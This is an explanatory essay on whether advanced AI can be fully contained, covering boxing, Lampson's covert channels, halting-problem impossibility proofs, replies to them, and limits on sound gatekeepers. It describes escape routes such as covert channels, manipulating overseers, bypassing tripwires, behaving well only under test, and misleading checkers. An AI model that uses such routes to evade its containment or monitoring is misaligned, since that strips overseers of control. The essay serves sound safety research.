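# Whether complete technical containment of advanced AI is feasible, and what it costs society

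## What complete containment means and why it poses a dilemma

Containing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means running it so that it affects the outside world only in ways its overseers allow. Containment is complete when this is guaranteed. The hardware, software and working rules that separate the system from everything else are its container, or box. A simple container might consist of a computer without a network connection, an operating system that limits which files the AI can reach, and a rule that a trained person reads each answer before anyone acts on it.

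The idea attracts attention mainly because of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Developers unsure what such a system would do might still hope to confine it and use only its answers. Critics reply that any container that lets useful answers out will also let harm out, and that the system is worthless if nothing gets out. Others think this reply is too strong, because an imperfect container can still be worth having.

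### What the guarantee covers

An AI with no robot arms and no internet connection still affects the world if someone reads what it writes. So *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, treats confinement as both a restricted environment and strict control over the information that crosses its boundary.

Complete containment guarantees that an AI has no unauthorised effects, so it can fail even when an overseer approves everything that leaves the container. Suppose an overseer approves a drug design that the AI has produced, and the drug has a second effect that the AI intended and nobody else foresaw. Containment has failed, because the overseer authorised the design but not that effect.

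Partial containment uses restrictions to make unauthorised effects less likely or less harmful, but unlike complete containment, it does not rule them out. It comes in many degrees.

Alignment is the attempt to give a system aims that fit what its developers or users intend, while containment works on the system's surroundings. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) write in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that an AI would not need a container if it had learned human values and helped its developers find and fix its faults. They add that experience with software suggests developers are very unlikely to get this right the first time, so the container is for the versions they get wrong. Control is the broad term for keeping a system's effects within what its overseers allow, by containment or other means.

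An off switch also differs from a container. The science writer Brian Clegg, quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, suggested that people could always pull the plug on a dangerous AI, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies it. But this would not undo whatever the system had already sent out, and somebody would have to notice the danger in time. Some designs automate this with tripwires, monitors that shut the system down when it appears to behave dangerously. Babcock and colleagues point out that an AI with full control over its own hardware might bypass or remove its tripwires, whereas a container with internal boundaries could keep the AI from reaching them or even knowing what they are. An off switch therefore needs some containment to keep working.

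If development halts, there is no dangerous system to contain. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. A sealed machine that never produces output provides no more than a halt would, but its owner can still loosen the seal later.

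### One system, or every system

Containment can also mean containing the technology, a much larger undertaking that requires preventing anyone, anywhere, from building or running a kind of AI outside a container. Even if a laboratory kept its own system perfectly sealed, the technology would be uncontained if a competitor ran a similar system with a full internet connection.

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now leads Microsoft's AI division and argued for containment in a 2023 book. He often uses the word to mean containing AI as a technology. In *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), an Axios report based on an interview, he wanted governments to license powerful systems. Axios noted that "containment" once stood for the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion and that people now hear it mostly in connection with nuclear power. A later Microsoft AI essay, *Towards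 Humanist Superintelligence*, makes containing and aligning superintelligence an open-ended job for every laboratory, start-up and government. Suleyman also uses the word for a property of a product, as when he called containment and alignment "necessary prerequisites" for releasing superintelligent tools, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

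Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, distinguish confinement from containment. They use "confinement" for restrictions built into an AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" for any measure that restricts the AI's ability to affect the rest of the world, including measures taken by the rest of society or by other AIs. The distinction is useful because a proposal for an air-gapped computer needs quite different evidence from a proposal for an international licensing regime. Most writers use the terms interchangeably. Babcock and colleagues, for example, state that they take boxing, containment and confinement to mean the same thing.

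Barrett and Baum also require much less than a complete guarantee. They count containment as successful if the AI does not gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological and other power to dominate the world. An AI that leaked messages for a year but never got near such power would count as contained. Two authors can therefore disagree about whether containment is possible because one means preventing every unauthorised effect and the other means preventing a catastrophe.

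### From leaky programs to leakproof worlds

The containment problem predates advanced AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the program's results but also wants to be certain that the program passes nothing to its owner. Lampson sought a method that would prevent any program from leaking data, even if some programs no longer worked under confinement.

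One rule is enough to achieve this. Under "total isolation" the confined program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson judged the rule "quite impractical", since a program depends on the operating system for ordinary services such as reading and writing data, and even these can carry a leak. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- storage that the confined program can write to and an outside program can read;
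- legitimate channels, such as the bill that the owner receives for the program's use;
- covert channels, paths by which information gets out although nobody designed them to carry information, such as the load that the program puts on a shared machine.

Even very small channels matter, because information theory shows that if the program has any effect on the load, a suitable code can get a message through the noise reliably, though perhaps very slowly. Restricting the form of the bill can cut what it reveals to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that getting to zero would take more far-reaching measures. His solution was to let the customer fix in advance everything that enters the legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down. Enforcement might take a lot of resources. Customers who could accept some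 leakage could use fewer by limiting how much information the covert channels could carry. Lampson had therefore already described the choice between complete and partial containment in 1973, including the difference in the resources each would take.

Lampson's customer did not have to fear the answer itself. The program might do its job badly, and Lampson saw no general technical remedy for that short of certifying the program, but a cheated customer would at least have the wrong output as evidence. The customer loses that protection when the program is cleverer than the customer and its bad answers look like good ones. Much of the later argument about AI concerns this case.

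In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confining AI "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to their release.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the problem its best-known form. He proposed that the "singularity", a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, should happen inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out. People could watch the systems there and decide whether to let them into the real world. But Chalmers pointed out that the simulation would be of no interest unless people could observe it, and observing it already lets information out. A system that understood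 human psychology could also work out how to persuade people to release it. Designers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well, including any hints in the simulated world's design about who had made it. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless".

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) takes up Chalmers's challenge and connects it to the older one from computer security. The paper defines an "AI confinement problem", reviews existing solutions and proposes a protocol for a more secure environment. Yampolskiy claims only that the protocol might delay harm from superintelligence while people benefit from it. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, applies Lampson's rules and his distinction between legitimate and covert channels to AI. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, while a processor's cooling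 fan could become a covert one if the AI controlled its speed. Yampolskiy considers long-term confinement unlikely but hopes to give researchers a little more time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* places containment within a wider set of methods for controlling an AI. It divides these into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13* lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing minimises the system's interaction with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its environment so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its abilities or its information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses a set boundary. *Motivation selection method*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, names direct specification (writing down goals or rules), domesticity (giving the system only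 modest aims), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out the right values) and augmentation (enhancing a mind whose motives are already acceptable). A summary of the book from IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, adds that Bostrom wanted either kind of method in place before a system reaches superintelligence, because it might be impossible to impose any limit afterwards.

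Containment in this scheme is mostly boxing, supported by tripwires and some kinds of stunting. According to the guide's summary, Bostrom notes that a boxed AI must interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

### The dilemma, premise by premise

The argument that complete containment defeats its own purpose has four steps.

1. A contained system is useful only if its output influences the world.
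2. A system far more capable than its overseers can use any output, or any leak, for influence that they have not authorised.
3. So complete containment of such a system permits no output, and hence no use.
4. Giving up that use costs society a great deal.

If all four are right, people who build such a system must either put up with an incomplete container or forgo the benefits.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world. Developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because it could not cure cancer or transform engineering, which are the things its builders want it to do.

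Premise 1 is hard to deny, even for a sealed system used only to teach its makers about itself. The test results will influence whether they release it, and a system that knew this would have a reason to behave well in the test.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. One reason to believe it is that a clever system might manipulate whoever reads its output. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts this reason but relies on a more general one. Suppose the AI talks to a single person, Alice, and she builds the new technology it describes. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will be carrying out many steps that she does not fully understand, and the AI will in effect be acting in the physical world through her. This can happen even if Alice is not gullible, as long as she does what the project was set up to do.

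Premise 2 concerns what a system can do, whatever its aims, because a guarantee has to cover the worst case for as long as nobody can vouch for those aims. The premise also covers any output. If even one kind of output were both useful and certain to be harmless, complete containment would allow it, and step 3 would weaken from "no use" to "limited use". *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* reaches a similar conclusion through a separate argument that doesn't involve Alice. It holds that limits inherent in computing make total containment impossible in principle.

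The first three premises concern containing a single system, but Premise 4 shifts slightly to containing the technology, meaning everybody's systems of that kind. If one laboratory seals its system, it loses its investment, but society loses little as long as others can supply the same benefits. Society loses a lot only if all such systems stay sealed.

### What the other side disputes

Opponents of the argument mostly accept premise 1. They dispute the requirement that containment be complete and the assumption that overseers don't improve while AI systems do.

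*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* makes a case for incomplete containment. An oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The paper concedes that oracles are not particularly safe, because people can still fall for traps or come to depend on the answers, but it calls them "strictly safer" than general AIs and recommends adding further layers of precaution. Chalmers reached a similar conclusion. He thought that confining a far superior mind might be hopeless, but that the early stages offered better prospects and that a virtual world was almost certainly safer than a robot body. Someone who reasons this way can fully accept step 3 without being troubled by it, because it rules out only a guarantee, which they don't require.

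The claim that control can grow along with capability goes against premise 2, which assumes a wide gap between the system and its overseers. Two of the interventions Barrett and Baum list would narrow that gap. One is enhancing human abilities, and the other is using AIs to stop other AIs, where more intelligent enforcers may tend to be more effective. Babcock and colleagues agree that a container is no long-term solution, but they want one so that researchers can safely test unfinished systems and develop ones with better aims. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, regards the matter as engineering. He expects machines to make mistakes, even big ones, and people to correct them as they correct their own.

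Defenders of the dilemma answer that some mistakes leave nobody to correct them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, writes that for threats to humanity's existence "there is no such thing as partial safety", and adds that methods of limiting capability are at best temporary. Much therefore depends on whether a container's failures would be small and early enough for people to learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment could work in principle, but they reject the plan of keeping an unaligned system in a box and still getting good results from it.

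People divide differently over premise 4. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the first three premises and call for a halt, so they consider a halt worth the lost benefits. Others doubt that so much would be lost, because less capable systems might supply much of what people want from AI.

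## The proof that no program can detect every harmful program

Premise 2 of the dilemma relies on a gap in ability between an AI system and its overseers. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, published in 2021 by the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues, argues against total containment without assuming that gap. It proves that no program can determine, for every other program, whether running it would harm people. The proof is short, but it builds on older results about what computers can do, and its relevance to containment depends on an unusual definition of "containment".

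### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will ever halt. A program that prints a greeting halts at once, while one that counts upwards without limit never halts.

Running the program doesn't always show whether it will halt. If it is still going after a year, it may be about to finish or it may go on forever. For example, a program could work through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains unproven, is that no such number exists, so the program halts only if the conjecture is false. Anyone with a reliable test for halting could settle the conjecture by applying the test to this short program.

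In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that, for some properties of programs, no test works on every program. He reasoned about an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the tape is infinite and the running time unlimited, so no task counts as impossible merely for lack of memory or time. Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute anything that any computer can, which means that if no Turing machine can do a task, no real computer can.

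A common version of the proof supposes that a perfect halting test exists and uses it to build a program, Contrary, that defeats it. Contrary takes the text of a program as input and applies the test to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, Contrary halts. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the test predicts. This contradicts the assumption that the test is perfect, so no such test can exist.

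Computer scientists therefore call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time. Individual cases can still be easy. Some tools automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish, and report "unknown" when they find no proof.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has it. The theorem doesn't cover features of a program's description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can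 check by counting.

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that can correctly judge the behaviour of every possible program, but some individual programs can still be proved safe. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to verifying "aligned" behaviour in AI and concludes that such guarantees "can never be total". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Both are right about a verifier that has to judge every possible program. But a program that ignores its input and prints "hello" behaves safely on infinitely many inputs, and a verifier can establish this from its single line of code.

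### How the proof works

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They write R(D) for R running on D. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and otherwise lets it act.

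The strategy consists of two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if R(D) would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) is a gatekeeper, a person or program that decides whether a program may run or an answer may leave a container. It calls Harm, then disables R if the result is TRUE and lets R run if it is FALSE. Control is trivial to write once Harm exists, so the proof concentrates on Harm.

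Harm must not hurt anyone, so it can't run R in the real world to see what happens. The paper infers that Harm would have to simulate R in isolation, but the proof rules out every method, including one that only reads R's code.

The proof assumes an exact definition of harm and gives the program Harm the whole state of the world as data. A real laboratory would have neither. The limit that the proof finds therefore does not come from vague definitions or missing information.

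The next step is to construct a troublesome program called HaltHarm. It takes as input a Turing machine T and an input I for that machine, and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T halts on I. The first step harms nobody, because a Turing machine only reads and writes symbols on its tape, and the paper treats it as "isolated from the external world". So HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I.

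Now suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input. Then, for HaltHarm, it returns TRUE if T halts on I and FALSE if it does not. Anyone could find out whether a program halts by inserting it as the first step of HaltHarm and applying Harm to the result, without running either program. Harm would then solve the halting problem, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

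For example, if T searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, HaltHarm harms people only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Harm would therefore have to settle the conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

The argument also works for behaviours other than harm. If HarmHumans were a routine that plays a tune, the same steps would show that no program can detect every program that plays a tune. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) borrows the HaltHarm construction and extends a relative of Rice's theorem to a program's observable behaviour in general, including operations that are not part of its computed result.

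### From all programs to one superintelligence

The proof so far concerns the set of all programs, but a superintelligence would be a single system. To connect the two, the paper assumes that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine from a description of it. It also assumes that D includes every input such a machine could run, and that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. In support, Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who follows strict rules is "in effect a universal machine". They then derive the corollary that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

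However, a machine that can run any program won't necessarily do so. Suppose R is an interpreter that carries out whatever program it finds in D, including any harmful operations. D could then contain HaltHarm, so no algorithm could determine for every D whether R would do harm, and the corollary holds for this machine. Suppose instead that R can simulate any program but is designed never to carry out the harmful operation. R still fits the assumption, but a checker that always returned FALSE for it would always be right. The proof doesn't exclude such machines, so it doesn't show that every superintelligence is impossible to check.

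The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, went further than the proof. It reported that the team had shown it to be "fundamentally impossible to control" a superintelligent AI. In the release, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, explained that the containment algorithm might halt its own operations. People would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the algorithm unusable. But Control does not start R until Harm has returned an answer. If the analysis never ends, the AI never runs, so people lose the use of the system but are still protected from it. Operators could also set a time limit and refuse to run the AI if Harm has not returned an answer by then.

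### What the theorem leaves possible

Control requires blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. Without the second requirement, the impossibility proof no longer holds, because a one-line program that blocks everything never lets a harmful program through.

A gatekeeper that blocks everything fails the paper's test, because a machine counts as containable only if the control strategy allows its harmless actions. Complete containment more usually means a guarantee against unauthorised effects, and permanently sealing a machine meets that standard. The theorem is therefore about sorting harmless programs from harmful ones, and it gives no reason to think that isolation fails.

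The published text supports this reading. Before its formal argument, the 2021 paper describes a hypothetical perfect container in which experts test the AI and decide whether to let it out, then considers whether they could be sure of verifying that it was harmless. The first version of *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, from 2016, instead considered whether people could guarantee "successful containment". The abstract also changed, from calling "such containment" impossible to calling "total containment" impossible. According to both versions, people could isolate an AI completely, for instance in a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals, but doing so would mean giving up the AI's enormous potential benefits.

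The theorem rules out one way to resolve the dilemma, which is an automatic filter that stops every harmful program and releases every harmless one. A filter can still stop every harmful program if it also stops some harmless ones.

The theorem applies even to a superintelligent checker, because it would still be a program. The 2021 paper concludes that there are therefore mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk. The intelligence of the program under inspection makes no difference either. HaltHarm has only two steps and no intelligence, and the same limit applies to ordinary software.

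Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day and it hasn't happened. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn are harder to predict. But they add that computability theory cannot settle this question. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a special danger needs other grounds, such as the system's ability to manipulate people or invent technology they don't understand.

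### Proofs about particular systems

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge answered the paper a month after its publication, in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021). CSER accepts the core of the argument, which it traces to Rice, but objects that engineers are interested in particular programs and don't need a procedure that works on arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also cites successes in formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets a specification), including a proof that an operating system was correctly implemented.

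The reply also challenges the assumption about universal machines. Developers could in principle build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER draws on Turing's remark that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program. But people choose what to do for reasons, and hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle.

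The same distinction weakens another claim in the paper. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program displays superintelligence. But people wouldn't need to classify every possible program. They could give one system a range of hard tasks and compare its results with those of the best humans.

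The paper had already addressed part of CSER's case. It accepts that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argues that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence. A machine that helped with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a programming language that can express any computation.

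The point about language is weak. It may still be possible to prove whether a particular program written in a general-purpose language is harmful, even though no single method will work for every program in that language.

The point about inputs is better. A train-scheduling program deals with a limited set of situations that its designers can describe in advance, while a machine managing an epidemic would have to respond to whatever happened. Proving its advice harmless would require an exact account of how, say, closing schools affects everyone involved, and nobody has a theory of society that precise. But this obstacle comes from ignorance about the world, which the theorem assumes away by giving Harm a perfect definition and complete data. The obstacle would remain even if the machine could run only a narrow class of programs.

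Engineers have a better chance of proving something narrower, for instance that the software around an AI lets it write to one screen and nowhere else. That proof would not show that the words on the screen were safe to follow. CSER grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, which it calls "a great potential source of risk".

The 2021 paper uses busy beavers to show how hard proofs about particular programs can become. Among all Turing machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians knew them only for machines with fewer than five states. The best five-state candidate halted after 47,176,870 steps, but no one had been able to prove that about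 40 other machines run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, confirming that the candidate is the five-state busy beaver.

The episode partly supports both sides. People settled one case of an undecidable problem, but it took decades, even for machines with only five states. The paper notes that the methods needed grow more complex without limit as the number of states rises, and considers it reasonable to assume that checking a superintelligence would be harder still. This last step is an analogy rather than a further theorem, and engineers can design software to be easier to verify, whereas nobody designed the difficult five-state machines to be easy to understand.

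In a concession missing from the 2016 version, Alfonseca and colleagues also note that researchers make progress on other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. The same approach to containment would at best leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful.

Whether a small error rate is good enough depends partly on which programs it is measured over. A checker might be right about almost all programs of a given length and still be wrong about the one a laboratory has built. Developers select their systems for unusual ability, and a sufficiently capable system might write code designed to mislead the checker. An average over all programs would be a poor guide to such a case. The kind of error matters too, since blocking a harmless program sacrifices some usefulness but lets no harm through.

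### Why Yampolskiy still expects control to fail

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) surveys impossibility results from many fields. Yampolskiy agrees with CSER about what the theorem covers, writing that Alfonseca and colleagues proved the containment problem unsolvable "but only for arbitrary programs". He still concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

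One of Yampolskiy's reasons is that developers may not take the approach CSER describes. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who writes that "we would be toast" if we had to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it. Russell argues that designers can instead build a particular machine with safety properties in mind. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but thinks it unlikely in practice.

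He supports this with a rough calculation. A leading machine learning conference might draw 10,000 people, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. He infers that researchers concerned with safety have about a 1% chance of building the first general AI. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, their chance rises to about 9%. That leaves about a 91% chance that people will have to deal with what he calls an arbitrary AI.

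Attendance figures are poor evidence for this, because a few well-funded groups may matter more than thousands of other researchers. Yampolskiy also uses "arbitrary" in two senses. In Rice's theorem, it means that a method must work for every possible program, but in his estimate it describes a system built without much thought for safety. Such a system is still one particular program, and proving things about it can be possible under the theorem. It might still be very hard to analyse, which is the stronger part of his argument. CSER's remedy requires developers to make their systems transparent, but they may prefer whatever method produces capable systems soonest.

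Yampolskiy also has arguments that don't depend on arbitrary programs. In one, he supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most this shows that nobody can predict every decision. Containment requires a much more limited prediction. A beginner at chess cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves, but can be sure that none of them will move a piece off the board.

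He draws a similar lesson from the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot control a superintelligence because they cannot model it. This is a serious problem for overseers who want to steer everything the system does. Building a barrier is easier, because a prison wall can work without a model of the prisoner's mind. But the wall must still withstand whatever the prisoner tries, and its designers may not think of everything.

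Yampolskiy's own central proof concerns obedience. An AI given the order "Disobey!" fails to follow an order whether it obeys or not, so complete control through explicit commands is impossible. People could instead let the AI decide what is good for them, but then they would no longer be in control. Yampolskiy regards everything between these extremes as a trade-off between safety and control that guarantees neither. The paradox does show that no machine can obey every conceivable order, but containment doesn't require an obedient machine, and overseers lose nothing by never giving the order "Disobey!"

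The survey's conclusion is also less absolute than its title. Yampolskiy concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he calls a simple program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable. For systems in between, he accepts that developers could give up some capability for some control, and that the result could be "very beneficial" with only limited risk. He rejects this compromise for superintelligence because he thinks a single failure could be permanent.

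## What a gatekeeper that never makes a mistake has to refuse

The impossibility proof does not rule out a sound gatekeeper, which never admits a harmful program but may refuse harmless ones. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle of Universidad San Sebastián in Chile works out what a gatekeeper must give up to be sound. In his model, an AI assistant writes programs, and the gatekeeper decides from the code alone whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has a finite rulebook and can approve a program only on the basis of a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

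### Watching catches violations but clears nobody

A rule might forbid a program from ever performing one operation, such as opening a safe. If the program breaks the rule, its overseers can prove it by giving the number of steps after which the safe opened, and anyone can check this by running the program for that long. They can't prove obedience this way, because a program that has run for a thousand steps without opening the safe could still open it at the next one.

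Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so any practical trial run will end with the safe still closed. Pérez-Acle tried runs of up to a million steps, and the program passed them all. A comparison program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

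A program that cannot be certified now may be certified later. In September 2026, the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version of Goldbach's conjecture, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). This version states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Any gatekeeper with the proof can now certify a program that opens the safe only if it finds an exception to this statement, which no gatekeeper could have done before.

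A certificate can be quick to check even if it took a long time to find. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that one appeared in November 2026, as about 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations that support the proof checker Lean endorsed it the next day.

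But a certificate covers only the rule as written. Karazoupis (2026) showed this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* by submitting a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture to Lean. It replaced the exact equation with a subtraction that turns negative results into zero, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checks in the test accepted the proof, although the original conjecture remains open.

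Pérez-Acle also considers two rules that are harder to certify. The first is confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same thing whichever of two secret memos it reads. Lampson's customer wanted something similar, but Pérez-Acle's observer has no clock, so leaks through timing don't count. Obedience can't be certified in general, because two outputs that agree so far may differ later. Some violations can't be confirmed either. If one run has published a line and the other nothing, the second may be leaking the secret by its silence or may only be slow.

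The second rule is that the program must eventually answer every request. A program that answers requests today may not answer them tomorrow, and until an answer arrives, a request that will never be answered looks the same as one that will be answered later.

Pérez-Acle proves that, for a rule about visible behaviour, evidence can certify every program that obeys only if a finite record of a program's behaviour can permanently settle that it has obeyed. A rule that a program must publish a signed statement before acting can meet this condition, but most of the rules a container has to enforce begin with "never", and those rules don't meet it.

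### The safe program outside every rulebook

Suppose the code for checking certificates is n bits long. Pérez-Acle constructs a slightly longer program, q, which searches all certificates for one that certifies q itself and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified q, q would find the certificate and open the safe, so the rulebook would have approved a harmful program. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies q. This means q's search never succeeds and the safe stays shut, so the gatekeeper has to refuse a program that would have harmed nobody.

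The program q is n + O(1) bits long, where O(1) is an overhead that doesn't depend on the length of the rulebook. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple rulebooks with checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the overhead was between 938 and 949 characters. Adding a rule that admits q produces a longer rulebook with a q of its own, so every sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs.

Users lose less from these refusals than it seems, because the theorem applies to programs, not to the services they provide. Since q never does anything visible, a user could run an empty program instead and lose nothing. Under the forbidden-operation rule, every safe program has a replacement that the gatekeeper can approve. A programmer can make it by replacing each forbidden instruction with one that stops the program. A safe program never reaches those instructions, so the new version behaves exactly as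 before. The gatekeeper can then approve it by checking that the forbidden instruction appears nowhere in its text.

If programs must answer every request, users can lose a real service. Suppose that requests and answers are numbers, and list all the programs that a sound rulebook certifies as always answering. A new program could respond to request k by running the k-th program on that request and adding one to its answer. The new program always answers, but its answer to request k differs from the k-th program's, so no certified program can replace it.

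Containment consists mostly of prohibitions, so how much a gatekeeper that never makes a mistake has to refuse depends largely on whether overseers can tie each prohibition to a program instruction they recognise. They can do this easily for "never open a network connection", but not for "never give advice that starts a war", because the same instruction prints good and bad advice, and removing it removes both.

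*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) finds a similar division among rules for AI agents that send email, move money and edit files. A monitor with reliable yes-or-no tests can enforce some of these rules exactly. But a rule against sending personal information depends on judging whether a message contains any, and that judgement can be wrong.

### What a time limit buys

Operators can stop any program after, say, an hour. The gatekeeper can then determine whether the program would open the safe within that hour by running a copy in isolation for the same length of time. A more advanced gatekeeper could try to get the answer sooner by reading the code.

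Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can do this for every program and always be right. The proof uses a variant of Contrary, the program that defeats any halting test. This variant runs the gatekeeper on its own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict that leaves the program time to act is wrong. An infallible gatekeeper must therefore spend as long on this program as the time limit allows, to within a constant factor.

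In a simulation of eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the one that ran each program for the full number of steps was always right. The other seven failed every time against programs written to defeat them, but some of these failures were harmless. The gatekeeper that refused everything was wrong only because the program it refused then did nothing.

Checking programs is still hard when their memory is finite. A program with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so after that many steps it must have repeated one, and it then cycles through the same states forever. If it hasn't done something within 2ᵐ steps, it never will, so a checker can in principle settle the question. But in the worst case an infallible checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps, and roughly as much memory as the programs it judges, or more. For a program with 300 bits of memory, less than 40 bytes,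 2ᵐ is about 10⁹⁰.

A gatekeeper that is always faster than a full run must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no verdict. Overseers can instead run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. In the worst case, this takes about as much computation as an infallible check in advance. A sandbox can recognise and block an attempt to open a safe, but it does not protect against a harmful plan that people read and then carry out.

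### A list instead of a verdict

Overseers need certain programs to run and no harmful program to run, but they rarely need a verdict on every possible program. Let O be the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit and P the set of all harmless programs. A set A of admitted programs is good enough if O ⊆ A ⊆ P, meaning that it includes everything in O and nothing outside P.

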